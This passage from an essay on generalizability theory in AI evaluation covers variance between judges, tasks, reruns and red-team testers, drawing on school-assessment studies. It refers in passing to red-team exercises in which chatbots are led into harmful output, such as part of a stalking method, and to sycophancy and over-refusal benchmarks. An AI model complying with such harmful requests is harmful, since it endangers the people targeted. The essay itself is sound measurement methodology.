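Researchers often analyse differences between responses without accounting for which model wrote them. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in single ratings came from differences between the responses. A developer could use that figure to decide how far to trust one expert's rating of one response, but it doesn't show how reliably the experts could rank two chatbots. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats language models and prompts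 as facets, so any overall difference between models counts towards absolute error, even though a company comparing models would want to measure that difference.

A design can also be poor for judging individual transcripts but adequate for comparing models, as Vermont's scoring was poor for individual pupils but adequate for statewide averages. A comparison over hundreds of transcripts can be reliable despite many random misjudgments, because the errors largely cancel out.

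Errors don't cancel if a rater reacts to one model in the same way every time. The experts in the mental health study disagreed about how much an AI system should take on. One who thought that chatbots should stay out of therapy might mark down a more forthcoming model in every conversation, and more conversations wouldn't help. The formula gives the limit. With one rater and an unlimited number of tasks, the generalizability coefficient can't rise above:

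σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × rater)]

In California the pupil × rater component was zero, so using a single rater imposed no such limit. Anand measured the limit for language models used as judges. Nine models scored responses from 42 AI systems on a 0-to-5 scale. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chatbot tasks, the limit for a single judge was .60 when all nine were included. Three of the nine were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge. Without them, the limit was .80.

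The two figures differ because Anand defined the universe of acceptable judges in two ways, so neither can be called the reliability of MT-Bench. Readers can't interpret a coefficient if the company that publishes it doesn't name its universe. The way the judges were questioned mattered more than the choice of universe. In a smaller experiment, the limit rose to .99 when judges chose the better of two responses instead of scoring each one.

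### Too few models to compare

California's coefficients are based on 120 pupils, but AI evaluations often compare only five or six models. With so few models, it is very hard to estimate the variance between them, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each coefficient.

Suppose that the universe scores of five models came from a normal distribution and an evaluator knew them exactly. The 95% confidence interval for the variance of that distribution would still run from about 0.4 to 8.3 times the evaluator's estimate. With 120 models, it would run from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate. Testing the five models on more tasks would make their scores more precise but would not make the interval narrower than 0.4 to 8.3 times the estimate.

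*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran into this problem with over 60,000 scored responses. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three kinds of scaffold (software that breaks up a task or has the model work on it in several steps). The overall safety scores of the five models with complete data had a generalizability coefficient of .25, with a 95% interval from .00 to .88.

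The estimate also depended heavily on which data were included. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised it to .58, and restoring the items Gringras had excluded lowered it to zero. Gringras correctly concludes that a single composite safety score can't justify releasing a model, but the reason is that the coefficient is unknown. A different set of models might have given a much higher one. His projection of .51 for a larger design of 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds is no more certain, because it uses the same estimates.

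Counting models can also exaggerate how much evidence there is. Anand's 42 systems were 14 models, each with three prompt settings. Models from one developer may share training data and methods, so they are not independent draws from a larger population. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) analysed a number read from the internal activity of seven models and found that only 0.8% of its variance came from differences between models. Adding a family of models whose values didn't overlap with the others' raised the coefficient sharply. The researchers reasonably treated this as a sensitivity check rather than as their result.

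An evaluator could produce the same rise on purpose by adding an old, weak model to the comparison. This would increase the spread between models, and so the coefficient, but the evaluator would know no more about the other models. Anand found the reverse when he kept only ten current frontier models, with differences between systems making up just 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance on three of his four sets of questions.

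*Knowledge without Wisdom* uses a Bayesian method that attaches an interval to each coefficient. Doing so is honest, but a very wide interval is little help to someone choosing a model. The better option is usually to report a standard error, because σ²(δ) and σ²(Δ) contain no term for the variance between models. Anand calculates the smallest difference between two systems that would be statistically significant:

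minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

This figure was uncertain by about 7% either way, while the variance between systems was uncertain by more than 100%. With 30 questions, one judge and one run, the minimum detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale, depending on the questions. A true difference equal to that minimum would reach significance only about half the time.

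Brennan had made a similar case for standard errors in schools. If the goal is to measure each pupil's own level, a low coefficient may be tolerable as long as the individual scores are precise. California would have needed three tasks and one rater to get a 95% interval two points wide, and 12 tasks to narrow it to one point.

A company can calculate a standard error for the difference between two models' failure rates without assuming anything about other models. Suppose that chatbot A fails on 12 of 80 goals and chatbot B fails on 6 of the same 80. Both fail on two goals, A alone fails on ten, and B alone fails on four. The difference in failure rates is 7.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.6 points calculated from the goal-by-goal differences. The 95% interval runs from roughly −1.5 to 16.5 points, so the company can't rule out that the chatbots are equally safe.

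This interval covers only the variation that the company sampled, which comes from the choice of goals and chance differences between runs. If one tester did all the probing and one rater did all the scoring, it doesn't account for the possibility that another pair would have favoured B less. Similarly, the California standard errors leave out any day-to-day variation in pupils' performance, because pupils took the test only once.

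### Whether the theory assumes that models are like people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to evaluating AI with tests borrowed from psychology and education. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

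They argue that test developers choose and check their questions by studying how a particular group of people answers, and that nobody has shown the questions work the same way for a language model. They add that the trait itself may not apply to a model, because researchers defined it by observing people.

Personality questionnaires illustrate both problems. They usually include opposed statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and the scoring reverses one of them. Some models choose the same answer to both. Their score then lands near the middle of the scale, where the human average also tends to be, so they look human for a reason unrelated to personality. Before comparing people with models, Sühr and colleagues would require measurement invariance. It means that a person and a model with the same level of the trait would be equally likely to give each answer:

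P(answer | trait level, group) = P(answer | trait level)

This is a convincing case against reading a personality into a model's questionnaire answers, but a much weaker one against generalizability theory. Truong and Koyejo distinguish a score that stands for an average over hypothetical repetitions from one that stands for an underlying ability that produces the answers. A universe score is only the first kind. A smoke alarm tested in many rooms with many kinds of smoke has a universe score, and nobody needs to suppose that the alarm has a trait.

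The assumptions behind the error formulas are therefore mostly about sampling. Evaluators assume that the goals, raters and runs they used are exchangeable with others in the universe, that the draws are independent, and that it makes sense to average the scores. These assumptions can fail for AI models in ways they don't for pupils. A developer may update a model without notice, so a second run a month later may test a different system. But evaluators can check for stored answers, related models and unannounced updates without taking a position on what goes on inside a model.

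They also have to say what mix of tasks the average covers. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that is better at law can get a higher average than one that is better at chemistry because there are more law questions. This would be a problem even if models were exactly like people.

The population argument does mean that evaluators need to estimate the variance components again for their own models, rather than reuse the estimates from studies of pupils. Trained raters added almost no error in California, but that finding is about those raters, tasks and pupils.

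People assume a trait when they explain a score or extend it beyond the universe of generalization. "This chatbot would fail on about 15% of goals like these" is a claim about sampling, while "This chatbot is unsafe" suggests a lasting disposition that would also show up with other kinds of request. The many-facet Rasch model makes a stronger assumption than generalizability theory, because it places each tested system at a single point on one underlying scale.

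A G study can provide evidence that a supposed trait doesn't exist. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measured five models' preferences among 15 outcomes, using five different instruments. The part of a model's preferences that stayed the same across instruments accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and the part that changed with the instrument accounted for 18.6%. The coefficient was .35 with five instruments and five repeats, and .05 with one instrument and one repeat. A result from a single instrument is therefore weak evidence of the model's own preference.

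A high generalizability coefficient doesn't show that scores measure the intended trait. Kishore deliberately biased his simulated scores so that all three models gave longer responses higher marks than human raters did. Because the models shared this bias, the analysis treated it as a real difference between responses. He detected the bias only by comparing the models' scores with human scores and checking whether the gap grew with length.

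A low coefficient does not always mean that the measurement was poor. In Gringras's study, the interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variance, so the models' ranking depended heavily on which kind of safety he tested. This interaction is error if safety is one quality, and using more benchmarks would reduce it. But if avoiding bias and resisting sycophancy are separate abilities, the interaction reflects real differences between the models, and averaging would hide them. The variance component is the same in both cases, so it can't show which interpretation is right. Shavelson gives the example of elementary teachers, who do different things when they teach mathematics and English. Averaging their performance over the two subjects could mislead, so he suggests analysing the subjects separately when people rank differently on them. A company could do the same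 with bias and sycophancy.

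## How much results depend on the tasks and runs sampled

The pupil × task interaction made up 48% of the variation in California's science scores. Shavelson and colleagues analysed four other performance tests the same way, two of them from the armed forces, and the share was higher in all four.

### Pupils, machinists and riflemen

| Test | People tested | Person × task share of variation | Coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks needed for .80 |
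|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science investigations | 50 pupils | 82% | .15 | about 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 pupils | 49% | .21 | 15 |
| California science | 120 pupils | 48% | .32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 sailors | 60% | .19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 marines | 55% | .12 | 35 |

In the Marine Corps test, retired non-commissioned officers watched riflemen carry out 35 tasks, such as giving CPR, measuring distances on a map and installing a field telephone. Each task had up to 36 steps, which the examiners marked right or wrong. The examiners added almost no error, but a marine who did well at CPR might do badly with the telephone, so his score depended heavily on which tasks he got.

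Only the Marine Corps test had enough tasks to reach a reliability of .80. The Navy test had 11 tasks and needed 17. In the mathematics study, raters scored three tasks, but it would have taken 15 to reach .80.

In the two school science tests, the interaction accounted for 48% of the variation in California's test and 82% in the other. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain the gap, because California's prescribed the steps while the other study let pupils plan their own investigations. If so, open-ended tasks give less consistent results, which would be a problem for red teams that value free probing. However, the two studies also tested different pupils, and the researchers couldn't tell which difference caused the gap.

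The New Standards Project had the same problem with much longer tasks. In spring 1993 it tried out 28 mathematics tasks on 20,393 pupils, and the long ones took one to three hours each. Linn, Burton and colleagues analysed six sets of long tasks in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics* (1995). They estimated that the pupil × task interaction accounted for 23% to 46% of the variation, and in every set the choice of tasks caused far more error than differences in rater severity.

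The most reliable set would have needed eight tasks, each scored by two raters, to reach a reliability of .80 when judging pupils against a fixed standard. At one to three hours a task, that is 8 to 24 hours of testing. The least reliable set would not have reached .80 even with 15 tasks. To narrow a pupil's 95% interval to one point on the four-point scale, the least reliable set would have needed 11 tasks with two raters or 13 tasks with one, so adding two tasks had the same effect as a second reading of all 11. Each set of estimates comes from only 37 to 63 pupils, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all six sets show the same pattern.

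Medical educators call this pattern case specificity. A student who correctly diagnoses a patient with chest pain may fail with a patient who has a rash, because the two cases draw on different knowledge. Many medical schools therefore examine students on a series of short encounters with patients or actors, where they might once have used a single long case. Like an examiner who uses one long case, a red team that spends a week on one elaborate scenario may learn a lot about the model's behavior in that scenario but very little about its behavior in others.

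### Objections to the finding

People who wanted to replace multiple-choice tests found these results discouraging, and some tried to explain them away. Shavelson and colleagues answered two of their arguments.

Some reformers argued that the researchers had defined the subject too broadly. If "science" includes leaves, rocks and dying fish, pupils will be better at some parts than others. Shavelson and colleagues replied that California had built its test to fit the state's own science framework, and the variation was large there too. The state therefore had the problem whether or not the definition was sensible, but this leaves open whether science is a single ability. Someone who thinks it is several abilities could accept every number in the table and ask for separate scores.

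Other reformers argued that the tasks weren't similar enough. The researchers replied that making tasks more alike might make them less representative of the subject. They also pointed to Electric Mysteries, whose six boxes all pose the same kind of problem. Even there, the biggest source of error was that children did better on some boxes than on others.

The evidence from the boxes is harder to dismiss, but each child tested each box only once. If a child got the fourth box wrong, we can't tell from the scores whether the child misunderstood that kind of circuit or just lost concentration for a minute.

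Shavelson and colleagues also thought the result shouldn't have surprised anyone. A multiple-choice science test typically has about 40 questions, and nobody would trust a test with only five.

### When each task is given only once

In 1997 Lee Cronbach and three colleagues pointed out that in nearly all of this research, pupils did each task on only one occasion. A pupil who does badly on a task may lack the skill it calls for, or may do better at the same task on another day. An analysis of single-occasion data includes both possibilities in the pupil × task component. Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (1998) acknowledge in *On the Assessment of Science Achievement* that researchers had rarely given tasks twice because of the expense.

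If pupils have lasting strengths and weaknesses, a test developer can make a small sample of tasks more representative by grouping similar tasks and drawing some from each group. Grouping doesn't reduce the variation in scores that comes from pupils having good and bad days.

Shavelson and colleagues gave two tasks twice, in May and again in October, although only to 26 pupils. In Paper Towels, pupils worked out which of three paper towels absorbs the most water. In Bugs, they tested whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places, and light or dark ones. Two raters scored the pupils' notebooks.

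| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Pupil × task × occasion | 59% |
| Pupil × task | 32% |
| Pupil | 4% |
| Everything else | about 5% |

Most of the variation came from pupils who did relatively well on Paper Towels on one occasion and relatively well on Bugs on the other. If the researchers had tested only in May, they would have counted all of this as pupil × task variation. Their 1999 reanalysis, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, agreed with Cronbach's group that both this variation and pupil × task variation had contributed to what the researchers had called task-sampling variability.

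The 59% figure may not be typical, because it comes from only two tasks, two occasions and 26 pupils. The pupils were also a uniform group who mostly scored well, so differences between them were bound to be small. And five months is long enough for some children to learn about one topic and forget about the other.

The advice to use many tasks still held after the correction. With one rater and the variance components from these 26 pupils, ten different tasks given once each would leave an error variance of about 0.21, while ten repeats of a single task would leave about 0.77. Repeating a task averages out a pupil's bad days, but using different tasks also averages out the pupil's strengths at particular tasks. However, the reanalysis weakened the hope that careful sorting would let a school use fewer tasks.

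The reanalysis also changed a conclusion about formats. In 1993 the researchers had compared four ways of giving the same tasks: watching pupils work, reading their notebooks, having them use a computer simulation, and asking short written questions. Pupils averaged 3.90 points out of 6 on the simulation and 1.85 on the short questions. The researchers had concluded that only notebooks could stand in for direct observation. The reanalysis found that the simulation did about as well as notebooks or direct observation, but that none of the three could closely replace another, because pupils' performance varied so much between tasks and occasions.

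If a test has only one essay question, rater or occasion, its effect can't be separated from the other effects, and the resulting reliability coefficient is usually too high. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. Repeating the study doesn't help if each repetition has the same flaw. Brennan's example is a testing company that reports high correlations between raters on many different essay questions, when each pupil answered only one of them. These correlations don't show whether a pupil who wrote one good essay would write another, no matter how many the company collects. A smaller side study in which some pupils answer two questions can help separate the effects.

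### Running a model again

A pupil who does the Paper Towels task in May and repeats it in October remembers something of the first attempt. A language model normally starts a new conversation with no trace of the last one, unless the developer has given it a memory. Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that researchers usually can't measure variation between repeated attempts directly in people, because people can't completely forget their previous thoughts. AI evaluators can give a model every task ten times in an afternoon and separate the effect of the task from random variation between runs.

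Anand checked 628 papers, and fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once.

Tests with fixed prompts can be repeated cleanly, but a rerun is harder to define when a tester is probing freely. Suppose a tester gets part of a stalking method from a chatbot after twenty messages. The company could have the chatbot rewrite its last reply from the same conversation, but this wouldn't show how much the earlier replies vary by chance. It could resend the tester's twenty messages in order, but if the chatbot answers the third one differently, the fourth may no longer make sense. Or it could ask the tester to start over, but she will have learned from her first attempt.

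In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent the same 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models 20 times. The 20 runs used five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature sets how much chance enters a model's choice of words). Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of requests did not get the same label all 20 times.

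These percentages overstate how erratic the models were, because a request counted as mixed if even one of its 20 labels differed from the rest. The judge also caused some of the stray labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of requests had mixed labels under one judge and 32% under another. A single reply from Llama matched the verdict from repeated sampling 92.5% of the time across all settings, and 90.3% at the highest temperature. An engineer who reads one transcript per request would therefore be misled about up to one request in ten.

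The models were inconsistent mainly on particular kinds of request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same label. Of the 112 requests to reproduce copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. He suggests that the models had no clear rule for whether copying text counts as harm. The four models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. Still, a red team that deliberately collects borderline requests should expect its results to change more from run to run than a team that asks how to make bombs.

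AI agents carry out a task in many steps using tools, so they have more opportunities to go wrong. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a set of research questions with known answers, 64 times per question. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variation that comes from some questions being consistently harder than others, ranged from .304 to .774. The researchers recommend trusting an improvement in accuracy only if this correlation rises too.

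That rule could mislead an evaluator. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with a coefficient of .304, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with a coefficient of .629. These figures imply that GPT-5's average would vary more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points compared with about 4 for GPT-4o, even though its higher coefficient makes it look steadier. GPT-4o's coefficient was low partly because it failed nearly everything, which left little difference between the questions. The standard deviation is more useful for judging how far to trust an average from one run.

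### More goals or more reruns

A company with money for another 80 conversations could rerun its 80 attack goals or write 80 new ones. Wang divides the variation in a score into two parts that bear on this choice:

total variance = variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task

Suppose that the chatbot always refuses 60 of the 80 goals and has a 60% chance of failing on each of the other 20. It will average 12 failures, or 15%. If the same goals were rerun, the failure rate would vary with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. A new set of 80 goals from the same source might contain more or fewer of the difficult kind, which adds variation with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Adding the two variances gives the original 15% a standard error of 4.0 points.

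| Design | Conversations | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80 goals, one run each | 80 | 4.0 |
| 80 goals, two runs each | 160 | 3.5 |
| 80 goals, ten runs each | 800 | 3.0 |
| 80 goals, unlimited runs | unlimited | 2.9 |
| 160 goals, one run each | 160 | 2.8 |

Doubling the number of goals does more than rerunning the old ones forever. Mustahsan and colleagues give the reason in a formula for n tasks with T runs each:

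variance of the average = (variance between tasks)/n + (variance between runs)/(nT)

For a fixed number of conversations, nT and the second term stay the same, so spreading the conversations over more tasks shrinks only the first term. In an example with 400 runs and five times as much variance between tasks as between runs, they calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Ten different tasks worked better than ten repeats in the Paper Towels data for the same reason.

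The rule assumes that new tasks are available and cost no more than reruns. A benchmark has a fixed list of questions, and a red team may need a chemist to write each new goal about weapons. Once the tasks run out, evaluators can reduce the error further only by adding runs.

Reruns are more useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, because the comparison cancels out much of the variance between tasks. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests such as mathematics and coding problems, and found that most of the remaining variance usually came from differences between runs.

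On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half would have to differ by 11 percentage points for a simple comparison of their averages to be statistically significant. Either comparing them problem by problem or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Automatic tests score the answers, so these figures include no disagreement between raters, and a red team would need larger differences.

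*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gives a way to plan how many runs to do when comparing set-ups on one task. If ρ is the reliability of a single run, the average of n runs has a reliability of nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Reaching a reliability of .80 therefore takes 4(1 − ρ)/ρ runs, which is 4 runs if ρ is .50 and 16 if it is .20. This reliability applies only to that task.

Repeated runs on the same tasks can produce a narrow interval that readers may misunderstand. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do engineering design, ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three times on 26 tasks and reported a 95% interval from .305 to .326 with the tasks held fixed. That interval is correct for those 26 tasks, but it leaves out how much the score would change with 26 others. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish benchmark accuracy,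 which is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider population of questions that set represents. A company that tells the public how often its chatbot fails is nearly always making a claim about generalized accuracy.

Evaluators can also raise reliability by choosing tasks on which systems differ. Anand had a language model score candidate questions and kept those with the widest spread of scores. With these questions, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variation, compared with 4% to 5% on two standard sets, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Selecting tasks this way is efficient for ranking models, but it distorts an absolute failure rate. If a red team drops every goal that all the models refuse, the rate will go up even though no model has become less safe.

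### More tasks or more ratings

Scores depended heavily on the tasks and very little on the raters, so the school researchers advised testing programmes to spend their money on tasks rather than raters. Some recent AI studies recommend nearly the opposite.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a simulation to real human ratings, such as judgments of how toxic or offensive social media posts are. They simulated one model whose answers followed the same distribution as the human ratings and another whose answers deviated slightly from it, then looked for the fewest ratings that would show the first was better. For a fixed total number of ratings, it could be better to use fewer items and collect as many as 100 ratings for each. With 1,000 items, one common measure showed a significant difference only when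 there were at least 25 ratings per item.

That measure, the mean absolute error, is the average distance between a model's answer and the average human rating. If people's opinions of a post range from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic", a single rating is a poor estimate of the average opinion, so a model that predicts the average perfectly will still appear to be wrong. Collecting more ratings per post will remove this error, but adding more posts won't, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out.

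When Homan and colleagues compared models by counting the items on which each came closer to the human average, more items with fewer ratings each worked better. A small change in an item's average seldom changes which model is closer.

The simulation treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice the same people rate many items, and a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used collections that record who gave each rating. When they accounted for repeat raters in a collection of toxicity ratings, the number needed to show a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

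The best number of ratings per item varied widely with the dataset and the metric. For accuracy, which compares a model's majority answer with the human majority, it was one on the toxicity ratings and 40 on DICES, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. For mean absolute error, it was 20 on the toxicity ratings and 100 on DICES, the highest number the researchers tried. When they cut DICES down to five raters, its results looked more like those for toxicity, so the best number depends partly on how many raters a dataset had originally.

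Both studies leave out the variation that dominated the school tests, because they simulated the worse model by adding noise to a copy of the better one. Neither model had topics on which it was strong or weak, whereas a real chatbot may refuse to help with fraud but agree to help with stalking. The simulations are good evidence about how many people it takes to measure opinion on each item, which a company needs to know if raters are split over whether a story breaks its rules, but weak evidence about how many kinds of request a red team should try.

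*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures the sources of error on two benchmarks. Three language models judged the safety of 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, an industry benchmark. The other benchmark, MMLU, tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions that have an answer key. The table gives each source's share of the uncertainty in the average score.

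| Source of uncertainty | Safety responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Some judges harsher than others | 43.8% | no judges |
| Judges differ over particular responses | 16.7% | no judges |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% | no judges |
| Items differ within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Models do better on different items | not estimated | 10.5% |

The judges caused most of the uncertainty on the safety responses, and the questions caused most of it on MMLU. On the safety responses, using three judges and three versions of their instructions would cut the standard error by 49% compared with using one of each, but would take nine times as many judgments. Using five versions of the instructions and running every combination eight times would take 120 times as many judgments as using one of each, and would cut the error by only a further 5%.

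The 43.8% comes from some judges being harsher overall, so it would matter much less when comparing models scored by the same judges. Messing kept the models' responses fixed and repeated only the judging, so his finding that repetition hardly mattered doesn't show that the models would respond the same way twice.

Anand's results do concern comparisons between models, and judges mattered there too. On AlpacaEval 2, one judge would have to score 153 questions to be as reliable as two judges scoring 30 each, so using two judges takes 93 fewer scores per model. These figures come from all nine of his judges, including the deliberately weak one, so a second judge would help less on a better panel.

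Generalizability theory can account for both sets of results. When a design has one task and one rater, adding a second of either halves the residual. A second task also halves the task interaction, and a second rater halves the rater interaction, so which addition reduces error more depends only on which interaction is larger. The task interaction was larger in all five tests that Shavelson and colleagues analysed.

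Suppose a red team finds the reverse, with variances of .30 for differences between chatbots, .05 for the chatbot × task interaction, .30 for the chatbot × rater interaction, and .35 for the residual. This could happen if the goals are all of one kind, but the raters disagree about whether fiction counts as harm and some of the chatbots write a lot of it.

| Design | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
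| One task, one rater | .30 / (.30 + .05 + .30 + .35) | .30 |
| Two tasks, same rater | .30 / (.30 + .025 + .30 + .175) | .38 |
| One task, two raters | .30 / (.30 + .05 + .15 + .175) | .44 |
| Two tasks, a different rater for each | .30 / (.30 + .025 + .15 + .175) | .46 |

Adding a second rater helps more than adding a second task, although both designs take two readings per chatbot. The last design, which gives each of two tasks to a different rater, also takes two readings and does better than either because it halves every source of error variance. A company that can't yet estimate its variance components could therefore start by giving each new task to a new rater, who reads all the chatbots' responses to it.

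The drawback is Brennan's problem of one. If only Ruth reads the transcripts for the fraud goal and only Carl reads those for the stalking goal, nobody can tell whether a surprising result comes from the goal or from the rater. Having both read a sample of the same transcripts would cost a little more and let the company find out whether to add goals or raters next.

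## The tester as part of the measuring instrument

When one tester does all the probing, her habits affect every transcript. New raters can read the transcripts, but they can't tell from them what a different tester would have found.

A fixed examination mostly avoids this problem, because every pupil gets the same tasks. In free probing, the tester chooses the topic, writes each message in response to the model's last reply, and decides when to stop.

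When a tester decides to stop can, by itself, change a result considerably. Suppose each attempt at a goal has a 5% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Against the same model, a tester who gives up after 10 attempts will succeed on 40% of such goals, and one who makes 20 attempts will succeed on 64%.

Conversations in real exercises vary widely in length. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people made 82 attempts to get harmful output from language models in sessions of about 45 minutes. The attempts averaged 6.7 turns but ranged from 1 to 26. In STAR, where the researchers suggested 10 to 15 turns but let testers decide when to stop, conversations averaged 16.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 11.3. Some of this spread comes from the models, since a tester who succeeds at once has no reason to go on.

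Testers can also influence which replies end up in the transcript. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the assistant offered two replies at each turn and the tester picked the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues point out that this gave testers twice as many chances to catch bad behaviour. If 10% of replies are harmful, a pair will include at least one harmful reply 19% of the time.

### Pupils who chose their own work

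Vermont's pupils had some of the same freedom, because they put their own "best pieces" into their portfolios. Koretz and colleagues suspected that the resulting variety of tasks was one cause of the low agreement between raters, but could not show it. After the second year, RAND's *Interim report, the reliability of Vermont portfolio scores* (1994) suggested that defining the types of task more conventionally might help with the writing portfolios.

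Free choice therefore makes work harder to score as well as to compare. A rater who has practised on transcripts of blunt requests may not know how to score one in which the tester spends twenty messages posing as a novelist.

In one respect the problem is worse in red teaming. The pupil who chose the pieces was also being measured, and knowing which work is good is arguably part of being good at mathematics. In red teaming the tester makes the choices, so a more skilful tester raises the model's failure rate even though the model hasn't changed.

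### Three kinds of reproducibility

A company that calls a red-team result reproducible could mean three different things.

| Check | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Re-rating: new raters judge the same transcripts | The whole conversation | Whether the verdict depends on who judged it |
| Rerunning: the company sends the same prompts again | The tester's messages | Whether the result depends on chance in the model's replies |
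| Repeating: a new team follows the same protocol | The model, the written instructions and the rubric | Whether the result depends on who did the testing |

Repeating an evaluation with new testers is a fair check only if they have not seen the first team's transcripts. The same raters should also score both teams' work, because otherwise a difference between the teams' scores could come from the raters.

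Psychiatrists make similar distinctions when they measure the reliability of a diagnosis. Two doctors who watch a recording of the same interview may agree, but another interviewer might have asked the patient different questions. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports tests of diagnoses from the main American psychiatric manual, in which two clinicians independently interviewed the same patient on separate occasions. This is close to repeating a red-team exercise, although a patient may also change between interviews.

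Agreement in those trials was often low. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists kappas of .46 for schizophrenia and .28 for depression. Its own study used written cases, partly to remove differences in interview style, but the 1,038 doctors still reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only .48. The two studies covered different patients and diagnoses, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure the effect of the interview. The result from written cases does show that judgment can be unreliable even without an interviewer, which is a reason to carry out all three checks.

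### One chatbot and two testers

In the invented chatbot test, a tester tried 80 goals and the chatbot failed on 12 of them, or 15%. Suppose the company gives her transcripts to new raters, who flag the same 12. It then sends her messages to the chatbot ten more times and gets between 10 and 13 failures each time. The result has passed the first two checks.

The company now gives a second tester the same 80 goals, instructions and time limit. He asks more directly and gives up sooner. The chatbot fails on 4 goals, or 5%, including 3 of the 12 it failed with the first tester. The failure rates differ by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference.

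Both testers followed the protocol correctly, but it didn't specify how to approach a goal or how long to persist. The company's engineers now know of 13 goals on which the chatbot can fail, and they should look at all of them. But the 15% measures the chatbot together with the first tester, and the first two checks could not have revealed this because both reused her messages.

### Anthropic's busiest testers

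About 50 of the 324 testers in Anthropic's exercise carried out about 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Those testers averaged roughly 620 attacks each, and the rest averaged about 28.

This concentration makes the exercise smaller than it looks. If testers differ in skill, the error they add to an average depends on each tester's share of the attacks:

effective number of testers = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

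If the 50 busiest testers had split their work equally, and the others had too, the effective number of testers would be about 77. The real number must be lower because the split within each group was unequal. The attacks also weren't all distinct tasks. Anthropic paid most testers for each set of five conversations, and some of them reused a single template with small changes.

Ganguli and colleagues used a mixed model to estimate how effective each tester was. The model included a random intercept for each tester, a constant showing how far their results differed from the average. One measure of success was the score another AI model gave to the most harmful reply in each conversation. Some testers were particularly effective.

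The researchers then checked whether these differences could explain their main findings about which kinds of model were harder to attack. The findings held when they fitted their statistical model with the tester constants, the harmfulness of what each tester set out to do, and the website that supplied the tester. This is reassuring about the comparison between models, especially as the researchers had assigned testers to models at random and hadn't told them which model they were using.

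The adjusted result is weaker evidence about what another team would have found. Giving each tester a single constant means assuming that someone who does well against one model does equally well against the others, which misses testers who are good at getting round one model's particular way of refusing. Adjusting for the skill of these 324 people also can't account for topics that none of them tried. The released data contained no attacks involving computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. When Anthropic's own staff tested the models informally, they found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the almost 39,000 attempts in the released data.

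To plan another exercise, a company would need the variance component for testers. In the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) counted the techniques that human attackers used in an exercise and attributed 25.5% of the variation to stable differences between people. That figure describes how people worked, not how many weaknesses they found, so a red team can't use it to estimate its own tester variance.

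The 15% failure rate had a standard error of 4.0 points from the choice of goals and chance between runs. To see why variation between testers matters, suppose that the failure rates different testers would find also vary, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Design | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 80 goals, one tester | 6.4 |
| 160 goals, one tester | 5.7 |
| 80 goals shared among five testers | 4.6 |

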